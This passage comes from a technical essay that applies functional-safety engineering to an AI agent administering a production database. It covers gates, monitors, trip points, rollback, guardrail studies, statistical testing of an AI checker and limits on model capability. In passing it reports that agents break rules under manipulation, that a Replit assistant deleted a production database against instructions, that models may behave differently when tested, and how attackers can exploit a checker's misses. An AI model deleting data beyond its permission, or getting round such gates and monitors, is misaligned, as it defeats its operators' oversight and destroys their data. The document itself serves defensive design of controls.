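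*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, from control, which monitors the system and intervenes where necessary. It notes that the boundary depends on what counts as part of the system. For example, a filter that blocks an agent's dangerous commands is a control on the agent, but the agent and filter together form a system that never carries out those commands.

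### An agent that administers a database

Suppose a company lets an AI agent administer its production database, which holds customers' orders and addresses. The agent deletes old records, reorganises tables and sends up to five commands a second. The hazard is irreversible loss of production data, meaning that the data is gone from the database and from every copy that could restore it.

As in the tank example, the hazard entry does not include a cause. The agent might misread an instruction, mistake the production database for a test copy, or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's message. These causes belong in the demand row, and a function that checks the agent's commands can cover all of them.

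The company should first remove whatever danger it can without a protective function. For example, if the agent's login cannot reach the backups, none of its commands can destroy both the data and the backups. Koch (2026) argues more generally in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* that filtering alone usually cannot make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools.

Some danger remains because the company makes a backup only once a night. In this example, a holding area keeps the old version of every row the agent deletes or overwrites between backups. It has room for 1,000,000 versions and discards the oldest once it is full. The discarded versions could include orders placed since the last backup, which exist nowhere else.

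### A gate or a monitor

A gate holds each command until a check is complete, while a monitor lets commands run and acts on what it observes afterwards. If an agent issues 5 commands per second and a monitor takes 30 seconds to stop it, 150 commands run first.

| | Gate | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that run before the response | 0 | Up to 150 |
| Effect of a slower check | The agent works more slowly | More commands run before the response |
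| Harm it can detect | Harm that the command and the current data reveal in advance | Also harm that appears only afterwards |

Koch recommends checking an action before execution when the rule is clear-cut, a machine can observe the relevant facts in advance, and a mistake would be hard to undo. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, "purchases above €5,000 require human approval" meets these conditions, but "supplier ranking should remain fair" does not. A ban on the database agent deleting whole tables clearly meets them.

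The main drawback of a gate is the delay it adds. A gate that handles one command at a time must process each within 0.2 seconds to keep up with five commands a second. That is plenty of time for a simple rule, but a person who took 30 seconds to approve each command would need 75 minutes for 150 commands.

A gate that checks each command separately can also miss commands that are harmful together. Deleting 1,000 rows may be routine, but doing so 1,001 times between backups overfills the holding area. The gate can prevent this by keeping a running total and blocking any command that would take it past 1,000,000 rows. The limit needs no margin for delay, because the total cannot rise while the command waits. The facts the gate checks must also stay true until the command runs. If it approves a deletion because a backup exists, that approval is no longer valid if the backup expires before the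 deletion runs.

A monitor is still useful for damage that nobody can recognise in advance. Suppose the agent converts prices using the wrong exchange rate. Each command looks valid, but afterwards the day's orders no longer match the payments.

### The trip point and the speed of harm

Suppose the company leaves the running total to a monitor instead. The database rejects any command that changes more than 1,000 rows, so the agent can add at most 5,000 old versions a second. The 30-second delay consists of up to 10 seconds until the next count, 5 seconds for the decision and 15 seconds for the agent's permission to write to expire. If the count can also be 20,000 too low, the trip point is

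1,000,000 − (5,000 × 30) − 20,000 = 830,000 old versions.

Without the limit of 1,000 rows per command, no trip point would work, because one command could delete 50 million rows and overfill the holding area before the monitor had counted anything. Even a limit of 10,000 rows would be too high, since 150 commands could then change 1.5 million rows. Pumps and pipes physically limit how fast the tank fills, but software often has no comparable limit until someone builds one in.

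The holding area has to keep and count overwritten rows as well as deleted ones. If the monitor counted only deletions, an agent could replace every address with a blank and the count would stay at zero.

### Why stopping the agent is not enough

A migration is a change to the way a database organises its data. Suppose the agent is moving 600,000 customer addresses to a new table, copying 1,000 at a time and deleting the originals after each batch. If the monitor stops the agent halfway, the old table contains only 300,000 addresses. The company's ordering software still reads the old table, so half the customers appear to have no address. If a nightly clean-up job deletes customers without addresses, stopping the agent could cause the company to lose those customers' records.

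"Agent stopped" therefore has the same weakness as "valve closed" on the tank. Jobs the agent scheduled earlier may also keep running under another login, just as petrol can enter through a second pipe.

Restoring last night's backup is not safe either. If the backup dates from 02:00 and the trip happens at 14:00, restoring it would erase 12 hours of customers' orders, which is the hazard itself. The safe state instead combines read-only access for the agent with a rollback, which undoes the agent's changes and keeps everyone else's. The entry could read:

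> The agent can read data but cannot change it through any login or scheduled job. The database contains all changes by other users and none of the agent's unfinished changes. It keeps all old versions for at least 72 hours, even if nobody takes further action.

At an assumed 1,000 rows a second, undoing a million changes takes about 17 minutes, during which the ordering software should not write to the affected tables. The software's write permission can be set to expire after 15 seconds unless the monitor renews it, so that writes stop if the monitor crashes, much as a valve can be designed to close on loss of power. But a rollback, like a cooling pump, needs working equipment until it finishes.

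Rollback cannot recall an email or a file sent to another company, and if a customer corrects an address after the agent has moved it, the rollback has to keep the correction. A better migration would copy all the addresses, check them, switch the software to the new table and delete the originals only days later. The agent could then stop at almost any point without harm.

The functional part of the sheet now looks like this.

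| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Production data disappears from the database and from every copy that could restore it |
| Demand | The agent sends commands that would destroy data without authorisation, through its own mistake or a wrong or malicious instruction |
| Safe state | Agent limited to reading; its unfinished changes undone; other users' changes kept; old versions kept for at least 72 hours |
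| Output action | The gate blocks the command; the monitor lets write permission expire, stops the agent's scheduled jobs and the discarding of old versions, and starts the rollback |
| Response time | Gate: before the command runs; monitor: 30 s to stop writing and discarding, and 20 minutes to finish the rollback |
| Trip point | Gate: a command that deletes a table or changes more than 1,000 rows; monitor: 830,000 old versions, or orders that do not match payments |
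| Detected faults | A fault in the gate or monitor ends write permission; no migration starts until a rollback has worked on a test copy |
| Bypass | Needs two administrators and a time limit; impossible from the agent's login |
| Reset and manual shutdown | An administrator restores write access after finding the cause, and can withdraw it at any time without the agent |

The failure and false-alarm rates need a different kind of evidence.

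### Rules for agents in practice

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied gates of this kind, which they call symbolic guardrails. These use ordinary program code to check an agent's actions, whereas neural guardrails use another AI model to judge them. They took written requirements from benchmarks for three agents and examined which ones code could enforce. They then ran OpenAI's GPT-5 with and without the guardrails.

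| Agent | Requirements code could enforce | Runs that broke such a rule without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and 88 of those needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The agents had all the rules in their instructions but still broke some. The older GPT-4o broke an enforceable rule in 52% of the airline runs. When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent, GPT-5 broke one in 62% of runs, or 78% with more general-purpose tools.

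The guardrails did not make the agents less useful. The gain for the airline agent was too small to be statistically significant, but the other two gains in the table were significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can then try something else. A message such as "this command changes 40,000 rows; the limit is 1,000" would similarly help the database agent continue safely.

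No run with guardrails broke an enforceable rule, but this follows from the design, because the same code defined and blocked the violations, and does not show that the rules were right. Language models wrote the medical agent's rules, and the experiment implemented only 23 of the 34 enforceable ones, mostly because the rest needed medical expertise. Newer models may break fewer rules than GPT-5, but a lower rate would not guarantee compliance.

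Code could not enforce requirements about tone, invented facts, some procedures or common sense. For example, the airline agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and deciding what counts as asking takes judgement. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule, but it would frustrate a customer who writes "I want my money back".

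Many agents lack even a vague rule of this kind. Among 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, 61% stated no requirements and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". All five benchmarks with checkable rules for the agent as a whole covered agents with a narrow job. The database agent is therefore a relatively easy case, and writing a complete set of rules for an assistant that can use a whole computer would be much harder.

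### A probability of harm as the trip point

When no precise rule covers a command, a gate could use an estimate of the command's risk. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose calculating an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm, and blocking the action if the bound is too high.

The method uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a weight, which is its probability given the data so far, and gives a probability that the agent's action, such as deleting a table that looks unused, will cause harm. The method finds the theory with the largest product of these two numbers and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound.

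| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing uses the table | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| A monthly job still stores data in it | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| It holds the only copy of some orders | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The monthly job has the largest product, so the bound is 0.2. The weighted average of the three predictions is 0.028. With a threshold of 0.05, a gate would allow the deletion if it used the average but block it if it used the bound.

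The bound can still be wrong. If the table holds the only copy of some orders, the true probability of harm is 0.9, not 0.2. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough independent observations from an unchanging source, the true theory gains enough weight to make the bound valid, but their proof does not establish how many observations that takes. When observations depend on each other, as an agent's usually do, the bound holds only with a certain probability, and raising that probability generally makes the bound less precise. Both results require the true theory to be among those considered.

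Because the check comes before the action, the threshold needs no allowance for delay. It does need an allowance for the number of actions. If 150 commands each carry a 0.001 probability of harm and the risks are independent, the probability that at least one causes harm is

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.14.

At five commands a second, that risk builds up in half a minute, so the sheet should set a limit on the total risk over a day or a whole task as well as a per-command threshold.

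A forum post about this work, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, adds that no theorem about a model's training can stop someone from adding the software that turns it into an agent. The company has to prevent that with access rules, much as it restricts bypasses.

### A weaker model as a safe state

Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of its model Claude Fable 5 describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. In the terms used for cooling systems, this is a degraded mode, because the system still answers but with less capability. A false alarm then makes the answer somewhat worse instead of blocking it, so the developer can set a more cautious trip point.

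The weaker model is a safe state only if the danger comes from the stronger model's ability, which is plausible for a request to break into a computer system. The weaker model would be a poor safe state for the database agent halfway through a migration, because it might make more mistakes with the same write access. In that case, it would also need to be limited to read-only access.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

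A trip point can also apply to a model as a whole. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to set common limits on AI development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training, and lower is better. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, reports that OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, on its own source code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. If the logarithm is natural, its perplexity was e^0.99 ≈ 2.7, equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely options for each next piece of text.

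Developers would agree not to pass each loss limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss is the trip variable, and the safe state is a pause at the current capability. Pausing a training run is easier than stopping a migration because a saved model does not change unless someone trains it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and a complete scheme for pacing AI development would need to mitigate them. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches the model to solve science problems and write code, among other things, so it misses any ability that stage adds.

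Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. If the same rate applied under a limit, the limit would act like a valve on the tank that let through half the flow when closed, and a normal year of progress would take about 23 months.

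Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models. It could also be too low, because developers who reached the limit would put more effort into the later stages of training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports perplexity as one measure among others, which seems the best use for it. Loss is available before the later training stages and can help forecast how capable a model will be, so it could serve as an early alarm, with tests of the finished model as the trip.

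Choosing the limit is a separate problem. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Perplexity does not measure capability directly, so someone has to work out which loss corresponds to which level of capability. That correspondence changes as later training improves, just as the tank's trip point has to change when the site fits a larger pump.

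### Objections to world models and specifications

The most basic objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that a verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the database agent, with ε at one in a million, this bound is 0.98 for an hour of continuous work but only 0.65 for a day.

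One proposal is to verify an AI system for limited periods, which also makes the proof easier. But verifying it for 24 separate one-hour periods gives the same 0.65 as verifying it for a full day, unless something reveals an error in the world model between periods. A monitor could look for such errors by comparing the number of rows each command changed with the number the world model predicted.

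Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because a guarantee has to cover every harmful plan and the AI needs only one that works. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can inspect.

They reply more generally that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That helps, just as it helps to record the filling rate beside the tank's trip point. But a written assumption can still be false, and a model of a whole society might contain more assumptions than anyone could check.

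People are especially hard to model, because an accurate model of human behaviour might be too complicated to understand. Dalrymple and colleagues propose allowing for any behaviour within a defined set instead of predicting what a person will do. The database gate is likewise designed on the assumption that the agent might send any command, so the world model only has to describe the database. This is feasible because people designed the database and wrote down its rules. No such rules exist for what a person might do with medical advice from a chatbot.

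Critics of specifications have a similar case, since nobody has a precise and complete definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a measurable substitute may match people's judgement in ordinary cases and fail once a capable AI optimises for it. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI systems can help to draft and criticise specifications. The first point shows only that other approaches share the difficulty. A proof could make matters worse by increasing people's confidence in a poor substitute.

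Their better reply is that limited specifications are useful too, such as one for a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. The database agent's rules are at about level 3, which covers hand-written specifications for limited properties. These rules protect the company only against losing data. An agent in the safe state can still read every customer's address and, if it has internet access, could publish them all without breaking any rule on the sheet.

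## Setting and supporting a failure probability for an AI system

The database agent's sheet still has no figures for how often the gate may let a harmful command through or block a harmless one. Rules in ordinary code cannot recognise every harmful command, so we assume the gate also contains a checker, an AI model trained to recognise commands that would destroy data.

### The target for the database agent

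Suppose the agent sends 10,000 commands a day, and one in 100,000 would destroy production data for good if it ran. The gate then faces 0.1 demands a day, or 36.5 a year. If the company tolerates one loss in 100 years, the gate may miss a harmful command with a probability of at most

0.01 / 36.5 ≈ 0.00027,

or about one in 3,650. The tank's target was only 0.002, although an explosion is much worse than a lost database, because the tank's trip faces one demand in 20 years.

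Agents do send such commands. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an incident in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The rate of harmful commands is the least certain figure in the calculation. If one command in 10,000 were harmful, the target would fall to 0.000027. The company can check the rate quickly, because the gate should block about ten harmful commands in the first 100 days.

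A failure probability of 0.00027 is in the SIL 3 band on the low-demand scale. But at 36.5 demands a year the gate is in high-demand mode, where one loss in 100 years, or 0.0000011 an hour, is SIL 1. The sheet therefore needs the number as well as the integrity level, as it does for the tank.

A supplier whose agent and gate served 1,000 such companies would expect ten losses a year, so it would need a stricter target. The same problem arises in aviation, where civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

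### Ten false alarms a day

If the checker wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless commands, it raises ten false alarms a day, or about 100 for each real one. The tank's sheet allows one false trip in ten years.

At 15 minutes each, the false alarms would take an administrator two and a half hours a day. The more serious risk is that administrators get used to approving blocked commands. If they approved one harmful command in 100 by mistake, the gate's miss probability would rise by 0.01, which is 37 times the target. Sending the agent an error message instead of referring the command to an administrator avoids this risk.

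Making the checker less sensitive would reduce false alarms but also let more harmful commands through. A limit of one false alarm a day, or 0.01% of commands, still allows ten false alarms for each real one, but an administrator has time to investigate one a day properly.

### Why a miss probability differs from PFDavg

The tank's PFDavg comes mainly from hidden faults, such as a stuck valve, that last until the next proof test. An AI checker can run without a fault and still miss particular commands. It will probably miss the same command again, so if the agent puts that command in a nightly job, the gate may let it through every night. Repeating an old test does not help, because the checker has not worn out.

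The miss probability therefore depends on which commands the agent sends. If the company replaces the agent with a newer model that writes commands differently, the miss probability can change even if the checker stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini likewise argue that the reliability of software in general depends on its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

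The gate's hardware can also fail. A demand would follow an undetected failure within about ten days on average, so a yearly proof test would come far too late. The sheet therefore specifies that a detected fault in the gate ends the agent's write permission.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several different models to detect malicious inputs, which would greatly reduce misses if the models failed independently. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs written entirely separately tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. The table shows this effect for two checkers whose misses are independent within each group of commands.

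| Harmful commands | Share | One checker misses | Both checkers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Hard to recognise | 2% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All | 100% | 0.011 | 0.005 |

The true figure is 0.005, about 18 times the target, but multiplying the overall rates gives 0.011 × 0.011 ≈ 0.00012, which seems to meet the target.

The agent and the checker can also share weaknesses, particularly if both use the same underlying model. A demand arises when the agent has already treated a harmful command as acceptable, so the checker must assess the commands that a similar model has already misjudged. At Buncefield, the stuck gauge similarly both caused the demand and kept the alarms from sounding.

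### How many tests the target needs

If the true miss probability is p, the chance of n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that p is no more than 0.00027, the company needs this chance to be at most 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00027) ≈ 11,000.

Waiting for 11,000 real demands would take 300 years. Running 11,000 tests on a copy of the database, at one a minute, would take less than eight days. If the checker misses one command during the tests, the required number of tests rises to about 17,000.

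Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which gives the probability of the event people care about. Their formula, applied here to demands instead of hours, assumes an observer with no prior knowledge. After n demands without a miss, the probability of no miss in the next m is n/(n + m). About 3,600 tests without a miss then give a 99% chance of a year without a loss. The two methods calculate slightly different quantities, and Littlewood and Strigini say the results generally agree to within a factor of ten.

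The formula also shows that a clean record is weak evidence of a low failure rate. After 11,000 tests without a miss, the chance of getting through another 11,000 is only 50%. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention "probably" has a failure rate below one in a million miles. That is correct, but only with 63% confidence. Reaching 95% would take three million miles without intervention.

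Fixing each miss as it appears has diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In one set of failure data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, increasing a program's mean time to failure by a factor of 3.6 took almost 12 times as much testing in total. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault. If developers retrain the checker after a miss, the count of 11,000 has to start again.

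*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. It rejects many readers' interpretation of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, often 0.0001 or 0.00001. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor needed a failure probability of 0.0000001, which would take 30 million tests to demonstrate. The database agent's target is modest by comparison, and cheap computing makes the number of tests manageable. The remaining doubts are whether the tests are realistic and whether the method for judging the results is right.

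### How well AI evaluations meet the conditions

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real demands. Evaluators usually write their own cases, but the failure probability depends on the commands this agent would send by mistake or under a malicious instruction. An attacker who finds a command that gets through can send it on purpose, which makes the miss probability for that attacker close to 1. Dalrymple and colleagues note that evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently, in which case more tests of the same kind would not help.

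The tests also have to be independent. If testers write 100 scenarios and have a language model rephrase each one 110 times, they have 11,000 test cases but perhaps little more evidence than the original 100 scenarios would give. A hundred independent tests without a miss can support a miss probability no lower than about 0.03.

Finally, someone has to judge each result correctly. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They used a language model to identify safety violations, which they acknowledge raises reliability concerns. If a judge overlooked a tenth of the checker's misses at random, 11% more tests would compensate. But a judge built on the same model as the checker might overlook exactly the commands that the checker misses.

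Testers can run each of the database agent's commands on a copy of the database and check whether they can restore the data. This is an advantage over most AI evaluations because it needs no AI judge. Realistic commands are harder to obtain. Testers can collect some by running the agent on the copy with misleading instructions and hidden malicious messages, but nobody can be sure that these instructions and messages resemble the attacks of the next few years.

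### Measured reliability of AI models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 airline tasks and on 165 general assistant tasks. They ran each task five times, and also reworded instructions, renamed data fields and made tools fail at random. Their measure of outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36.

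Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose considerably. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well but were more sensitive to rewording, which is worrying for a checker that must recognise the same deletion written in many ways. However, the newest models broke fewer safety rules, and severe violations were rare.

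Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. At a miss rate of 1%, the gate would let through a data loss about every three years.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every run, the five averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). They could solve every group at least some of the time, so their failures reflect inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

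These scores are not failure rates for ordinary use, because the exam consists of questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a checker reading database commands does not need. Even a perfect score would be little evidence that the gate meets its target, because counting each group as one independent test gives 136 tests, enough to support an error rate of about 2%.

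A checker that misses 3% of harmful commands could still be useful if rules written in ordinary code screen the commands first. If the rules stop 99.1% of harmful commands and the checker misses 3% of the rest, the gate as a whole misses a fraction of 0.009 × 0.03 ≈ 0.00027, which meets the target. But the commands that get past the rules are likely to be unusual, and the checker's miss rate for those may be far above 3%.

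### A proof is only as good as its world model

A proof can cover more commands than any number of tests. Suppose a verifier proves that the gate misses a harmful command with a probability of at most one in a million, provided that the world model is right. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that it is wrong, for example because it assumes that the nightly backup includes every table and someone has excluded one to save space. If the gate might then miss every harmful command, the most the company can say is

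P(miss) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01.

This is 37 times the target, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the model, so improving the proved bound to one in a billion would make no practical difference.

The company would soon notice an error that defeated the gate completely, because a harmful command comes about every ten days. An error that affected one harmful command in 50 would be harder to notice. The company would have almost a 50% chance of a first year without a loss, and might take such a year as evidence that the model was right.

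Tests can reduce the doubt. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, the gate still meets the target provided it misses no more than 2.7% of harmful commands in that case. About 110 representative tests without a miss would support that figure with 95% confidence, compared with the 11,000 tests needed without a proof. The tests have to use a copy of the real database and its real backups, because a simulation based on the world model would repeat the model's mistakes.

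The weak point in this argument is the 1%. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a method by its record. After n successes in n attempts, someone with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify 99%, a team would need 98 earlier world models of a similar kind, all correct. Writing again in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

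Another option is to make the proof depend less on the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would provide, from level 0, with no model, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. Level 3, a model that human experts have fully audited, seems realistic for a database. The whole sheet cannot reach level 5, but some rules come closer than others. For example, a gate that blocks every command changing more than 1,000 rows works regardless of what the rows contain or who uses them.

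### AI software in the third edition of IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly for validation at SIL 4. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

For AI, the third edition relies on the classification in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that sorts AI technology into classes by how far existing safety standards can cover it. The table shows how IEC treated each class in the 2025 draft of Part 1.

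| Class | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| I | IEC 61508 applies |
| II | IEC 61508 applies together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | The scope does not include the software; integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs it |

The draft scope of Part 3, which covers software, names classes II and III together, so it is unclear whether the two drafts agreed about class III. IEC has not yet published the final text, which may settle this. According to the final text's summary of changes, the new requirements linked to AI, human factors and security are limited to the hazard and risk analysis.

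ISO/IEC TS 22440 has three parts, and the third contains examples. According to the catalogue record, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee vote on that part closed on 10 April 2026, at a stage well before publication. So a company that wants to certify an AI checker now would have to work from drafts.

The 2024 report gives reasons for treating learned software separately. Engineers often use machine learning where no scientific model of the behaviour exists, which leaves them nothing to compare the software with. If the training data leave out an important case, the learned model will be wrong about it, and further training on common cases can make it worse at rare but critical ones. A system that keeps learning in service also moves away from the behaviour the testers examined. The company should therefore freeze the checker after testing and treat every update as a new checker.

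ISO/IEC also describes using a conventional safety function to protect equipment that an AI system controls. The rules in the gate's code fit that description, so the company can develop them under the existing standard no matter how unpredictable the agent is. Only the checker needs the new classes, which gives the company a good reason to have the rules stop as many harmful commands as possible.

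### Safety cases and numerical targets

Safety engineers disagree about whether a failure probability such as 0.00027 is worth stating when nobody can fully demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect consider probabilities unworkable for design faults and fear that demanding such figures wastes resources and encourages self-deception.

Guaranteed-safe AI, by contrast, requires a number. Dalrymple and colleagues argue, partly on political grounds, that if developers have to state numbers, society can decide how often it will accept harm of a given size. They also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% a decade. The comparison supports their case for theory, but the percentages come from counting collapsed bridges, and AI agents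 do not yet have a comparable record.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI developers for writing safety cases mainly to justify release by showing that tests found no dangerous behaviour. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions its makers took throughout development, not because test aircraft did not crash. They also oppose turning safety cases into fixed standards, because a case has to suit its context and change with the system until the system is retired.

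The two approaches overlap. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a safety case with quantified guarantees, and Feakins and colleagues want developers to set an acceptable level of risk. A safety case supplements the gate's target by justifying the assumptions that the tests were realistic, that the backups exist and that the checker does not share the agent's weaknesses. The numerical target makes it possible to judge whether the evidence is enough, because an argument that the gate has passed "extensive testing" could describe 100 tests or 11,000.

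In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini proposed stating a claim together with the confidence in it, for example "95% confidence that the miss probability is at most 0.00027". This seems the best form for the sheet because it shows both how safe the gate should be and how sure the company is. They say that if the evidence falls short, society can openly accept a less demanding requirement instead of overstating the evidence.

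The company has a further choice, which is to make a miss less harmful. If hourly backups that the agent cannot reach would allow it to recover from 90% of the commands the gate misses, the permitted miss probability rises to 0.0027 and the number of tests falls to about 1,100. Without that change, the remaining entries could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mode of operation | High-demand, with an estimated 36.5 demands a year at 10,000 commands a day |
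| Target miss probability | At most 0.00027 for each harmful command, with 95% confidence |
| Tests | 11,000 independent, realistic harmful commands on a copy of the database without a miss; repeated after any change to the agent, the checker or the backups |
| False alarms | At most one a day; an administrator reviews each one |
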